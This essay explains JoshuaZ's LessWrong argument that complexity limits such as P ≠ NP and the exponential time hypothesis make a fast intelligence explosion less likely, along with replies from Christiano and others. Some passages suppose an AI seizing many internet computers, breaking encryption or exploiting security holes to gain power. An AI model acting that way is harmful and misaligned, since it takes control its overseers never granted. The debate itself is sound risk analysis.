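# JoshuaZ's argument that computational complexity limits recursive self-improvement

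## What did JoshuaZ claim, and how strongly?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI improves its own design and the improved version makes the next improvement. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, traces the dream of self-improving software back to the beginnings of computer science. The feedback matters because a program that finds a better way of designing programs can use it in the next round. If each round yields more than the one before, progress speeds up, and the result is usually called an intelligence explosion.

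On LessWrong, a discussion site that grew up around the writings of the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, FOOM was the nickname for recursive self-improvement so fast that an AI goes from modest ability to superintelligence (ability far beyond that of the cleverest people) in hours or weeks. Yudkowsky had debated the idea with the economist Robin Hanson, who was sceptical, in a long series of blog posts from November 2008, and the site's users were still arguing over that debate around 2010. Yudkowsky pictured an AI whose programmers ask it for a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. This is a programming problem like any other, except that solving it gives the AI a better memory to use on the next one.

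Between about 2010 and 2014, a LessWrong commenter called JoshuaZ argued that computational complexity makes FOOM less likely. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, defines computational complexity theory as the study of the resources, such as time and memory space, needed to solve computational problems. JoshuaZ argued that if an AI has to solve problems for which no fast algorithm exists to improve itself, extra intelligence stops helping at some point, because there is no better algorithm left to find. He made the case piecemeal and qualified it as he went, so it takes some care to establish how much less likely he thought FOOM was, and for what sort of AI.

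### P, NP and the salesman's tour

Complexity theorists sort problems by how fast the solving time grows as the input gets longer. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm can solve in time bounded by a polynomial in the input's length n, such as n, n² or n³ steps. Length means the number of digits or symbols, which JoshuaZ had to explain more than once. Testing whether a number is prime is in P because the time grows as a polynomial in its number of digits, which is much smaller than the number itself.

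NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. The standard example is the travelling salesman problem, which might ask whether a salesman can leave home, visit each of four other towns once and get back within 100 kilometres. If somebody proposes a route with legs of 12, 20, 15, 31 and 18 kilometres, it takes a few seconds to add them up to 96 and confirm that the answer is yes.

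Finding the route is harder. Five towns allow only 12 round trips (counting a trip and its reverse as one), and a patient person could try them all. Ten towns allow 181,440. Twenty allow about 6 × 10¹⁶, which would take a computer testing a billion a second nearly two years. With twenty-five towns, it would need nearly ten million years. Checking a proposed route through twenty-five towns still means adding only twenty-five numbers. Cleverer methods skip most of the routes, but nobody has found one that solves the problem in polynomial time for every map.

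The tour question is NP-complete. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as everything in NP, and the NP-complete problems are the NP-hard ones that are themselves in NP. (Finding the shortest tour, which requires a route instead of a yes or no, is NP-hard.) Aaronson, in *P vs. NP for Dummies*, calls the NP-complete problems "re-encodings" of each other, because a fast algorithm for any one of them would yield fast algorithms for all the rest. They include laying out microchips and finding short proofs of theorems. Every problem in P is also in NP, but whether the two classes are the same is an open question. Almost everyone in the field expects that they differ, which is written P ≠ NP.

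JoshuaZ acknowledged that a proof that P ≠ NP would not show how hard any single instance of a problem is, such as one particular map of towns. He wrote that even if P ≠ NP, most people could work out a tour of four cities by hand, and that even if factoring turns out to be hard in general, nobody will struggle to factor 15.

### Where he made the argument

The earliest of the main discussions is under "The Curve of Capability", a 2010 post in which the LessWrong user rwallace argued against FOOM. In it, rwallace claimed that capability tends to rise by the same amount each time resources double; for instance, a chess program gains roughly the same number of rating points with each doubling of computing power.

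JoshuaZ entered the discussion on the other side, replying that better algorithms often help far more than better hardware. His example was RSA-129, a 129-digit number that cryptographers had published as a factoring challenge. Estimates that allowed for steady progress in hardware had said factoring it would take at least hundreds of years, but new algorithms made it possible much sooner. He concluded that an AI that was a very good mathematician might go FOOM.

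Most of the probability JoshuaZ gave to FOOM came from the chance that P = NP and that somebody could find a practical, fast algorithm for NP-complete problems. With such an algorithm, an AI could break all public-key encryption, take over a great many computers and design better circuits for itself. He gave a 97% chance that P ≠ NP, a 1% chance that P = NP is provable from the standard axioms of mathematics, and a 2% chance that those axioms cannot settle the question. Most of that 2% went to cases in which no fast algorithm exists anyway.

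Taken at face value, these figures put the probability of FOOM at not much above 2%, since more than half of it comes from cases where an event with about a 1% chance occurs. It would be a mistake to attribute that number to him, though, because in the same comment he said that the user cousin_it had persuaded him that P ≠ NP might be a much smaller barrier than he had once estimated.

Paul Christiano, later a well-known AI alignment researcher, told JoshuaZ that anyone who thought FOOM about as probable as P = NP had little reason to worry. Christiano was more confident than JoshuaZ that P ≠ NP, and at first offered to bet his life against a dollar on it, but he did not think it made FOOM difficult. They disagreed about whether P ≠ NP would limit a self-improving AI, and most later replies to JoshuaZ challenge the same point.

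JoshuaZ made his fullest statement of the argument in the spring of 2011. On 24 April, the mathematician John Baez published a blog post about why he was working on environmental problems when Yudkowsky would have preferred him to work on AI safety, and the LessWrong user XiXiDu opened a discussion of it titled *What To Do*. There JoshuaZ complained that many of the FOOM stories told on the site assume "massive software optimization", and that this conflicts with limits that computer scientists strongly believe in. When challenged, he went through the ways an AI might escape those limits. He concluded that an AI on an ordinary computer would have to improve its hardware and software together, but that one with a quantum computer might plausibly manage FOOM mostly through software.

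The need for hardware matters because hardware takes time to get. The AI would need either molecular nanotechnology or many cooperative humans with access to chip factories. JoshuaZ ended the comment by asking whether readers would like him to expand it into a post with citations and better organisation. No such post seems to have followed.

He returned to it in *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, which was up by 14 November 2011, when another LessWrong post linked to it. The post is a loose collection of doubts, and the main one is that each gain in intelligence may take more effort than it is worth. As a possible technical reason, JoshuaZ argued that self-improvement includes tasks such as designing circuits and managing memory, which contain NP-hard problems, so the design of new hardware and software could "quickly hit diminishing marginal returns".

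One reader did not see the relevance, and suggested that a system could keep improving itself by solving a vast number of easier problems. JoshuaZ answered that the problems involved in self-improvement appear to be the hard ones. His argument depends on this claim. Many things an AI might do in the world are computationally easy, and he could accept that as long as making a better AI is not.

The topic also came up in the discussion of *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, a list of common objections with short responses, posted on 22 November 2011. Within seventy minutes, a commenter there had linked to the earlier post. JoshuaZ later repeated the claim in a comment elsewhere on the site, and another user asked with some exasperation why he still believed it. In his reply, he gave his clearest account of what the claim covers.

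### The claim and its limits

Taken together, JoshuaZ's comments in these threads argue that an AI improving itself by rewriting its own software has to keep solving design problems that are NP-hard in general. If P ≠ NP in a strong sense, meaning that these problems are slow to solve in practice as well as in theory, no algorithm will solve them all efficiently, however intelligent its author. For many other routine computations, the known algorithms are already close to the best possible. Successive rewrites should therefore bring smaller and smaller gains, and an AI that relies on them is unlikely to reach superintelligence in hours or weeks.

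JoshuaZ's argument is about software-only self-improvement, meaning self-improvement through better algorithms and code on fixed hardware. The exasperated user had compared the complexity limits to the physical limits on computation, which certainly exist but are so far above human ability that they hardly matter. JoshuaZ thought this was a bad comparison. He estimated that Koomey's law, the observation that the amount of computing a machine gets from a given amount of energy doubles about every year and a half, could continue for about forty years before reaching a physical barrier. The limits that complexity theorists conjecture are much tighter. He also concluded that, with so much physical room left, an AI that could invent and build new hardware would face only comparatively weak limits.

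This claim is narrower than the one he made in November 2011, when he wrote that hardware and software design might both face diminishing returns. The two claims are partly compatible. Chip design also involves NP-hard problems, so an AI that cannot improve its software will find it harder to improve its hardware, a point he had made in the spring. But when pressed, he defended the narrower claim, which is easier to defend.

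Another large gap in the argument's coverage is that an AI can get more hardware without designing any, by taking over existing machines. In the discussion of *What To Do*, JoshuaZ conceded that an AI in control of a large fraction of the computers on the internet would probably become very powerful very quickly, regardless of complexity limits. He also pointed out that P ≠ NP would not prevent such a takeover. No known encryption system is based on an NP-complete problem, so all of them might be breakable even if P ≠ NP in a strong sense, and an AI might also find ordinary security holes unrelated to the mathematics. Many FOOM stories include such a takeover, and his argument counts against them only to the extent that the AI must first improve itself to carry it out.

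JoshuaZ wrote that a strong form of P ≠ NP makes FOOM "much less likely", but not impossible. He agreed that there was probably a lot of room for minds better than human ones, but doubted that an AI would improve that much in the hours or weeks that the standard stories allow. An AI that took decades to do so would not contradict anything he said.

JoshuaZ also noted that almost all of the important limits are conjectures, and that an intelligence explosion might be quite easy if P = NP in a practical way. He presented the argument as a reason to do more research on the question, not as "a slamdunk against runaway self-improvement".

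He also warned readers that he might be biased. In April 2011 he wrote that he might be trying to make something near his own field feel useful, and in November that he might be engaging in motivated cognition, since people have an obvious bias towards thinking that whatever is close to their own field is relevant. This doesn't make his argument weaker, but it does bear on his choice of examples. The travelling salesman problem and its relatives are the first problems that would occur to anyone who knows complexity theory, but they aren't necessarily what limits an AI trying to build a better one.

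The usual short summary of JoshuaZ's argument, that an AI cannot improve itself explosively if P ≠ NP, overstates it. The summary changes "much less likely" to "cannot", drops the condition that P ≠ NP must hold in a strong sense, and extends a claim about software to every route an AI might take. It is also far easier to refute, because one workable way around the hard problems would be enough, and JoshuaZ had already listed several such ways.

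## Which hard problems and unproved conjectures does the argument need?

JoshuaZ never numbered his premises, but his comments amount to this:

1. An AI that improves itself has to keep solving certain design problems, such as allocating memory and laying out circuits.
2. Those problems are NP-hard.
3. No fast algorithm exists for NP-hard problems.
4. So each improvement costs the AI more effort than the last, and returns diminish.

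Complexity theorists have proved that the general versions of these design problems are NP-hard. They conjecture, but have not proved, that no fast algorithm exists for them. The argument also assumes that self-improvement depends on such problems, which is a claim about engineering that no theorem can establish.

Even if all of this is right, diminishing returns don't follow automatically. NP-hardness is about how the work grows as the input gets longer. If designing each new version of the AI were a problem of the same size, each round would take about as much work as the last, and the gains wouldn't need to shrink. The argument works only if better AIs are larger or more intricate designs. This is likely enough, and JoshuaZ seems to have taken it for granted. The AI's present algorithms must also be close to the best possible already, because a problem with no fast algorithm may still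 have one much faster than the one in use.

### Colouring graphs and wiring circuits

JoshuaZ wrote that memory management involves graph colouring but didn't say how. The textbook example is register allocation. A processor keeps the values it is working on in a few very fast storage slots called registers, and most programs have more values than registers. Two values can share a register if the program never needs both at once.

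Suppose a program multiplies a price by a quantity to get a subtotal, works out the tax on the subtotal, and adds the two to get the amount due. To fit its five values into registers, we can draw a dot for each value and a line between any two that the program needs at the same time. One line joins price and quantity, and another joins subtotal and tax. We then colour the dots, using one colour for each register, so that no line has the same colour at both ends. Two colours are enough, so the five values fit into two registers. If a program needs more colours than the processor has registers, some of its values have to go to main memory, which is much slower.

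Programs with loops and branches can produce graphs of any shape. It is easy to tell whether two colours are enough for a graph, but for three or more colours the problem is NP-complete. There are about 7 × 10²³ ways to assign fifty values to three registers, while checking one assignment requires looking at each line in the graph once.

His other main example was circuit design, which he said involves a version of the travelling salesman problem. The problem arises in manufacturing, where a drill has to visit every hole on a circuit board and return to where it started. The holes correspond to towns, and the drill's travel time corresponds to distance. A shorter tour makes the board cheaper to produce but doesn't change the finished circuit.

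Wiring is a better example for his argument, and it leads to the Steiner tree problem, which he also named. Suppose wires can only run horizontally or vertically, and two pins lie 2 millimetres apart with a third 1 millimetre above the midpoint between them. Joining the pins directly takes 4 millimetres of wire, while adding a junction at the midpoint cuts this to 3. Shorter wires make a chip faster and reduce its power use, but with thousands of pins, finding the best set of junctions is NP-hard.

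Neither example gives much support to the claim JoshuaZ ended up defending, which is about software-only self-improvement. An AI on fixed hardware doesn't design circuits. Register allocation is a software problem, but a perfect allocation only makes the same program run faster and doesn't give the AI a better way to learn or plan.

Another LessWrong user made a similar point to him in November 2011, arguing that inductive inference, or working out general rules from examples, matters more to progress than any other mathematical problem. JoshuaZ answered that many forms of induction are NP-hard too. This is a better example than either of his usual ones, since an AI would benefit most from getting better at learning. Unfortunately, he didn't develop it.

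### Why P ≠ NP is not enough

If P ≠ NP, the time needed to solve an NP-complete problem grows faster than any polynomial, but that growth could still be very gentle. For example, a running time of n^(log log n), with logarithms to base 2, eventually outgrows every polynomial. Yet for an input of length 1,000, the exponent is about 3.3, which gives about 10¹⁰ steps, or ten seconds on a computer that does a billion steps a second. For an input with one symbol for every atom in the observable universe, the exponent would still be only about 8.

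The argument also depends on constants, which the standard complexity classes ignore. A running time of 2^(n/10,000) is exponential, but at n = 100,000 it is only 1,024 steps. JoshuaZ raised this problem himself and accepted that the constants might be small enough for an AI to do whatever it wanted for all practical purposes. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern makes the same objection to complexity arguments against powerful AI in general, and adds that they ignore the extra resources an AI could use and the disproportionate returns that a small advantage in intelligence may bring.

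JoshuaZ therefore asked for more than P ≠ NP. His condition in November 2011 was that P, NP, co-NP, PSPACE and EXP are all distinct "in a strong sense". Co-NP contains the problems for which a computer can quickly check a proof that the answer is no, rather than yes as in NP. For example, a single tour of 96 kilometres proves that not every tour is longer than 100 kilometres. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. EXP contains those it can solve in exponential time. Complexity theorists have proved that P and EXP differ, but not that P differs from any of the classes in between.

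The longer list includes problems that may be harder than anything in NP. JoshuaZ's example was Go, on boards of any size. Black can force a win from a given position if Black has a move such that, for every reply, Black has another move, and so on until Black wins. Problems in NP have only one layer of this, since they concern only whether a solution exists, with no opponent to reply. Paul Christiano, arguing with him at the time, replied that a player needs only to beat one particular opponent, not to know who wins with perfect play. Whether the player can beat that opponent is a question in NP, if only in the impractical sense that somebody could check a plan by simulating the opponent.

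JoshuaZ didn't define "in a strong sense", so the longer list has the same weakness as P ≠ NP. Two classes can be distinct even if the gap between them makes no practical difference. He needed a conjecture about actual growth rates to put a limit on what an AI can do with better software.

### The exponential time hypothesis

He found one in the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n switches, called variables, can be set to satisfy every rule in a list. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and is satisfied if at least one of the three is in its named position. ETH is the conjecture that, for some fixed number ε greater than zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(εn) steps in the worst case.

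JoshuaZ wrote that ETH, if true, puts "severe limits" on how much algorithms for graph colouring, the travelling salesman problem and Steiner trees can be improved. For graph colouring, a quick procedure turns any 3-SAT puzzle into a graph that can be three-coloured exactly when the puzzle has a solution. The graph is only a few times larger than the puzzle, so a fast way of colouring graphs would also give a fast way of solving 3-SAT.

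To see how severe these limits would be, suppose an AI solves 3-SAT with n variables in 1.308^n steps, roughly the growth rate of the best methods known before October 2026. A computer 1,000 times faster would let it handle only about 26 more variables in the same time, because 1.308²⁶ is about 1,000. If it could handle 100 variables before, it could handle about 126 with the faster computer, and it would need another thousandfold speedup to reach 152. JoshuaZ had this kind of diminishing returns in mind, except that these are returns to hardware.

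A better algorithm can also save time on the old computer. With 100 variables, a method that takes 1.5^n steps needs about 4 × 10¹⁷ of them, which would take thirteen years at a billion steps a second. A method that takes 1.308^n steps needs about 890,000 times fewer and finishes in under eight minutes. Cutting the base further to 1.01 would leave about three steps.

ETH is compatible with all of these bases. It implies that the base can't fall below some number greater than 1, but it doesn't determine that number. So even if ETH is true, an AI might still make enormous software gains on the problems JoshuaZ chose.

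ETH is also false. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had found an algorithm for 3-SAT that beats every exponential bound. The next day, Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presented a similar result. An internal Claude model had found it on 16 October with no human input, and the proof checker Lean has confirmed it. According to *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026), both algorithms run in 2^(n log log n/√log n) steps, give or take a constant factor in the exponent. Because log log n/√log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, both algorithms take fewer than c^n steps for any base c above 1, however close, once n is large enough.

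"Large enough" here means extremely large. Anthropic's algorithm turns the puzzle into a network of linked tables, merges groups of tables, and repeats the process on the smaller network. Majdoddin (2026) explains in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* why the gains come so slowly. Each extra level of merging multiplies the exponent by a constant factor, about 0.71 in the best version, but squares the number of tables. Each halving of the exponent therefore takes two levels, which raises the number of tables to the fourth power.

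Majdoddin estimates that, even after several improvements, the algorithm overtakes the older ones only at around 2^(8.6 billion) variables, while the observable universe has about 2²⁶⁶ atoms. Majdoddin also calculates that no algorithm of the same general design could beat the older ones on general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables. OpenAI's algorithm is no more usable. Szeider found in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it amounts to trying every possibility on any input that could fit in a computer's memory. The figures of 26 variables and 890,000 still hold for any puzzle that an AI could write down.

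Brunner and colleagues propose falling back on the satisfiability hypothesis, an older and weaker conjecture that Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt made in 1990. It allows the exponent to grow slightly more slowly than n, but not as slowly as n^0.99 or any other fixed power below 1. Most of the limits that follow from ETH also follow from this hypothesis in a slightly weaker form. The table gives the exponents x for which each conjecture rules out an algorithm that takes 2^x steps, where ε is any positive number, however small.

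| Problem | Ruled out if ETH were true | Ruled out if the satisfiability hypothesis is true |
|---|---|---|
| 3-SAT with n variables | any x that grows more slowly than n | n^(1−ε) |
| Three-colouring a graph with n dots | any x that grows more slowly than n | n^(1−ε) |
| Travelling salesman on a flat map with n towns | any x that grows more slowly than √n | n^(1/2−ε) |

Of the three problems in the table, the travelling salesman problem supports the argument least. Circuit boards are flat, so the exponent in ETH's lower bound grows with √n rather than n, and for 10,000 holes √n is only 100. ETH therefore limits the drilling of boards much less than it limits graph colouring.

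A faster algorithm for 3-SAT does not speed up every hard problem. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) studies problems in which the solution usually has to form one connected piece. It points out that the natural way of writing this condition as a satisfiability puzzle takes about n log n variables, and that the extra factor of log n cancels the saving. A salesman's tour has to form a single loop, so the same obstacle probably arises there. Colouring with three colours needs only two yes-or-no variables for each dot, so a faster 3-SAT algorithm does speed it up.

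JoshuaZ could replace ETH with the older conjecture and lose very little in practice. ETH's failure does more to weaken his appeal to expert opinion. He said that computer scientists strongly believe in these limits, and researchers had derived hundreds of results from ETH before it failed. P ≠ NP has much more support than ETH ever had, but as the examples above show, it isn't enough on its own for his argument.

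### The argument with Christiano

In the 2010 discussion, JoshuaZ tied most of his probability of FOOM to a practical algorithm for NP-complete problems. Christiano argued that such an algorithm would be even more dramatic than JoshuaZ supposed. He said a clever human with one could gain a dominant influence over society within weeks, for example by searching for short programs with useful behaviour. JoshuaZ doubted that people could exploit it so well. He also noted that general questions about what a program will do are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer all of them.

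JoshuaZ and Christiano both thought that FOOM would be plausible if P = NP in a practical way. This doesn't imply that FOOM is implausible if P ≠ NP, but JoshuaZ's argument needed that claim too. Christiano rejected it. He thought that a FOOMing AI could certainly exist on modern computers, and that the only real question was how likely humans were to stumble on one. He considered P versus NP the crudest question one could ask about the limits of computation, and thought the chance of FOOM depended on much subtler ones.

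Christiano and JoshuaZ tried to turn their disagreement into a bet. Christiano, who put the chance of P = NP at around one in a million, proposed that if a proof of P ≠ NP was generally accepted, JoshuaZ would pay him $10,000 with a probability of one in a million, which is worth a cent on average. If someone found an algorithm that provably solved 3-SAT in n⁴ steps or fewer, Christiano would pay $1,000,000. He would break even only if the chance of such an algorithm was about one in a hundred million, but he explained that if one existed, he would probably stop caring about the money. Elsewhere in the thread he conceded that he had been overconfident, because he had not allowed for the possibility that he and most other computer scientists were completely wrong about their subject.

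JoshuaZ wanted smaller stakes, a one in 100,000 chance of paying $1,000, which also has an expected value of one cent. He objected to n⁴ too, because the best known algorithms for some problems in P are slower than that, and he mentioned a test for prime numbers that takes about n⁶ steps. He later said he would accept the bet with n⁷ and his revised stakes. Christiano doesn't seem to have answered, so they apparently never agreed on the bet.

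Neither of them would have won anything yet, because P versus NP was still open at the start of December 2026, after a year in which AI systems had settled many famous problems. In early October, OpenAI released 372 results from a model that had tried about 4,000 open problems. Aaronson (2026), in *Podcast about the Topic*, noted that a proof of P ≠ NP was missing, "surely not for lack of trying". In late November, a Yam News report on the seven Millennium Prize problems still listed it as unsolved. The new 3-SAT algorithms don't settle the question, because their running time grows far faster than n⁷ or any other polynomial.

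### Time travel and quantum computers

JoshuaZ also listed ways around the hard problems that would work even if P ≠ NP. The most mundane is that the instances an AI meets may be easier than the worst ones. He also included closed timelike curves, the most exotic option, which are paths through spacetime that lead back into their own past. He cited Aaronson's result that a computer with access to one could quickly solve any problem in PSPACE, which includes everything in NP.

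The trick relies on history being consistent. Suppose a program receives a proposed tour from its own future. If the tour is short enough, the program sends the same one back in time, and otherwise it sends back the next tour on the list. A tour that is too long can't be the one that arrives, because the program would have sent a different one. So if a short enough tour exists, the program must receive one at the start, without anyone having searched for it. Nobody has ever found a closed timelike curve, so this loophole can safely be set aside.

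Quantum computers are a more serious possibility. JoshuaZ noted that most experts doubt quantum computers can solve NP-complete problems efficiently, but are less sure of this than of P ≠ NP. The main general-purpose speedup, Grover's algorithm, searches N possibilities in about √N steps, and researchers have proved that no quantum algorithm can do better by trial and error alone. Trying every setting of n switches this way takes about 1.414^n steps, which is worse than 1.308^n on an ordinary computer. Combining Grover's algorithm with the 1.308^n method, which works by repeated random guessing, cuts the time to about 1.144^n. An AI could then handle about twice as many variables as before, which would be useful but would hardly amount to an explosion.

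To do much better, a quantum algorithm would have to exploit some hidden structure in NP-complete problems. In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence used an AI system to prove the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which concerns how much quantum computers can gain in general. The conjecture grew out of a question that Aaronson began working on around 1999. Aaronson recounts in *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)* that Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein had announced an earlier proof but retracted it because of a flaw. According to *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, 2026), the theorem implies that for yes-or-no questions on most random inputs, a quantum computer can't get by with exponentially fewer reads of the data than a classical one.

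This makes huge quantum speedups on unstructured data less likely, but it doesn't settle whether quantum computers can solve NP-complete problems quickly. The theorem concerns how many times a computer has to read its input. An AI can read a 3-SAT puzzle in a moment, but the computation afterwards takes a long time. It is still unknown how much faster a quantum computer could do that computation.

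## Would an AI meet the hard cases in practice?

Worst-case complexity is the time an algorithm needs on the hardest instances of a given size, and average-case complexity is the time it needs on typical ones. P ≠ NP and the related conjectures are about the worst case. An AI that never met the hardest instances could improve itself a great deal even if those conjectures were true.

JoshuaZ had heard this objection before the "Curve of Capability" discussion. Earlier in 2010, the LessWrong post *What if AI doesn't quite go FOOM?* listed three things that might prevent FOOM, and credited JoshuaZ with help on the list. Humanity might destroy itself first, hardware might reach a physical limit, or software might reach a limit where even a very intelligent AI could find no better program to replace its own. When another user called the software limit silly, JoshuaZ defended it by citing the graph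 colouring and travelling salesman problems.

Cousin_it replied that an AI designing hardware doesn't need a method that works on every instance, because it can find and exploit regularities in the ones that arise. People seem to do this too. Someone who plays chess well can't easily transfer the skill to similar games, so much of the skill must be knowledge specific to chess.

JoshuaZ agreed that an AI was unlikely to need arbitrary instances of either problem. Much later, he returned to the thread and cited a technical paper on the average difficulty of NP-hard problems. He took it to imply that most instances of a natural NP-complete problem are much easier than the worst ones, unless NP-complete problems are easy in general. Together, he wrote, the two points "undermine the arguments I gave for software barriers to FOOM". He conceded more here than in 2011, when he mentioned both points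 as caveats but still thought that a strong form of P ≠ NP made FOOM much less likely.

### Random instances and structured ones

JoshuaZ said he didn't follow most of the paper's details, and his summary claims more than anyone has proved. Andrej Bogdanov and Luca Trevisan came close to it in 2003, but their theorem is about a method of proof. They showed that one standard method can't derive the hardness of typical instances from the hardness of the worst ones, unless some complexity classes that almost everyone thinks are distinct are the same. Typical instances might still be hard even if this method can't prove it.

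Random instances of some problems are easy. Suppose someone draws fifty dots and tosses a coin for each pair to decide whether to join them. The graph will almost certainly contain thousands of groups of four dots in which every dot is joined to the other three. Each group needs four colours, so a program can rule out three colours almost immediately.

David Mitchell, Bart Selman and Hector Levesque found in 1992 that the difficulty of random 3-SAT depends on the number of rules per variable. With two rules per variable, a puzzle has so many solutions that a program soon finds one. With ten, the program reaches contradictions after relatively few guesses. The hardest puzzles have about 4.27 rules per variable, where a large puzzle goes from almost certainly having a solution to almost certainly having none. A program may set dozens of variables in such a puzzle before it finds that an early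 choice was wrong. When a puzzle of this kind had no solution, the best solvers of JoshuaZ's day could fail to prove it at around a thousand variables.

Real puzzles can be far larger. Gwern cites a planning program from 2012 that translated a satellite-planning benchmark into a satisfiability puzzle with nearly 20 million variables and 70 million rules. It found a plan in 14.5 seconds, not counting the time spent on translation. Such puzzles have many regularities, because most things in the situation they describe don't affect most other things.

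The two points that changed JoshuaZ's mind are less related than he thought. Cousin_it was talking about regularities, and random instances have hardly any. Cousin_it's point is the stronger of the two, because the problems that come up in designing chips and compilers aren't random.

### Good-enough answers

In the April 2011 discussion, another user objected that although a program that breaks codes needs the exact answer, a program that designs things can usually use a good one, or even anything better than people's previous guesses. JoshuaZ replied that for some problems, especially those about graphs, researchers had shown that getting close to the best solution is as hard as finding it.

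Such results exist and are known as hardness of approximation results. An approximation algorithm is a fast method guaranteed to come within a stated factor of the best solution. In 1997, Johan Håstad showed how to translate any 3-SAT puzzle into a new one in which some setting of the switches satisfies all or nearly all of the rules if the original has a solution, but no setting satisfies much more than seven-eighths of them if it has none. A fast method guaranteed to satisfy nine-tenths of the new puzzle's rules whenever the original has a solution would therefore reveal whether the original has one. Tossing a coin for each switch already satisfies seven-eighths of the rules on average, because a rule fails only if all three of its switches are in the wrong position. If P ≠ NP, no fast method can guarantee much more than seven-eighths.

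The set cover problem also supports JoshuaZ's argument. Suppose a company wants the smallest team whose members together have every skill on a list of n skills. The obvious method is to keep adding whoever has the most skills the team still lacks. This guarantees a team no more than about ln n times the smallest possible size, or about seven times for a thousand skills. In 2014, Irit Dinur and David Steurer completed a proof that no fast algorithm can guarantee a noticeably better result unless P = NP.

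Graph colouring is even harder to approximate. David Zuckerman proved in 2006 that if P ≠ NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee to come within a factor of n^0.99 of the fewest colours for a graph with n dots. Giving every dot its own colour already comes within a factor of n, so fast algorithms can guarantee hardly anything better. Jakub Bulín, Andrei Krokhin and Jakub Opršal showed in 2019 that finding a colouring with five colours is NP-hard even when three are known to be enough.

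For the travelling salesman problem, the answer depends on the map. If going through a third town is never shorter than going direct, an algorithm that Nicos Christofides published in 1976 guarantees a tour at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest. A few months before JoshuaZ's fullest statement of his argument, Hajiaghayi (2010), in *BREAKTHROUGH in algorithms*, announced an improvement for distances measured in steps along a network. In 2020, Anna Karlin, Nathan Klein and Shayan Oveis Gharan extended the improvement to all maps where a detour is never shorter, although they could prove a reduction of only about 10⁻³⁶ in the 1.5 factor. Such improvements have a known limit, since guaranteeing a tour less than about 0.8% longer than the shortest is NP-hard.

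There is no such limit on a flat map. In 1996, Sanjeev Arora and Joseph Mitchell independently found polynomial-time algorithms that can come within any chosen margin of the shortest tour, such as 1% or 0.01%, though the running time rises steeply as the margin shrinks. Their methods also work for Steiner trees in the plane, the wiring problem that JoshuaZ named. Circuit boards and the layers of wiring on a chip are both flat, so his reply fails for the basic versions of both of his hardware examples.

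Hardness of approximation is also a worst-case result, so cousin_it's objection applies to it too. Gwern mentions a tour of 1,904,711 towns around the world that researchers had brought within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length by 2007. They knew this because they had separately calculated a lower bound on the length of any such tour.

### Chips, registers and learning

The largest travelling-salesman instance that Gwern lists as solved, pla85900, has 85,900 towns. It came from chip-making at Bell Labs in the 1980s, where the "towns" were points that a laser had to visit to customise a chip. The number of possible tours has more than 386,000 digits. In 2006, William Cook and colleagues proved that they had the shortest one. The calculation took about 136 years of processor time, spread over many machines, and most of that time went into proving that no shorter tour existed. A manufacturer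 could have done without the proof, since finding a good tour takes much less computation. Engineers were already solving the problem JoshuaZ chose to within a fraction of a percent of the shortest length, at the sizes they needed.

The evidence from register allocation is more evenly balanced. Compilers commonly convert a program into static single assignment (SSA) form, in which each name is given a value at only one place in the program's text. If the original program stores three different numbers under the name x, the converted one calls them x1, x2 and x3. Around 2005, several research groups noticed that the colouring problem is easy for programs in SSA form.

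Suppose a compiler goes through an SSA program, reaching each value's definition before any of its uses, and gives each new value a register as it goes. It only has to avoid registers holding values that the program still needs at that point. If the program never needs more than eight values at once, at most seven registers can be occupied when a new value arrives, so eight are always enough. Without SSA form, a name might receive values on two branches, and the registers chosen on one branch could clash with those chosen on the other.

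When the registers run out, choosing the best values to move to main memory is still NP-hard. So is minimising the extra copying between registers that the conversion causes. Compilers use rules of thumb for both, which lose some speed but don't stop anyone from writing better programs.

Learning is a more important test than chips or registers, and JoshuaZ was right that many forms of it are NP-hard. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in 1988 that even a neural network with three units is NP-hard to train, if training means finding settings that fit every example whenever such settings exist. Engineers routinely train networks with many billions of adjustable numbers. They start from random settings and make many small corrections, with no guarantee of reaching the best result.

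Some learning problems do resist this treatment. In one, the learner sees strings of random bits, each labeled by whether the number of ones in certain secret positions is odd or even. If a tenth of the labels are flipped at random, no known method recovers the positions efficiently once the strings are long. Cryptographers have built codes on this problem because typical instances appear to be hard. But it is hard because it has no partial regularities. A learner that knows all but one of the secret positions predicts no better than one that knows none. Speech, pictures and computer code do have partial regularities, so a learner can improve with each pattern it finds.

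### Does nature solve NP-hard problems?

Protein folding was another of JoshuaZ's examples. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. In 2011, JoshuaZ wrote that an AI trying to build a virus would have to predict how proteins fold, and that most models of folding are at least NP-hard. Aaronson's *P vs. NP for Dummies* also lists optimal protein folding as an NP-complete problem.

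The protein folding example caused a dispute in April 2013, in the discussion of Yudkowsky's paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. One reader said the paper needed more complexity theory, since an AI could presumably improve itself faster if NP-complete problems such as protein folding were quick to solve. Yudkowsky replied that protein folding cannot be NP-hard, because proteins fold inside cells all the time and no known physics can solve NP-hard problems. He later said the same of everything that has ever physically happened on Earth.

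Several people objected that this misuses the term. NP-hardness is a property of a whole family of problem instances of every size, so the term doesn't apply to a single event. Finding the shortest route around five towns solves an instance of an NP-hard problem and requires no exotic physics. Likewise, nature could fold the proteins that exist even if no fast method could fold every conceivable protein.

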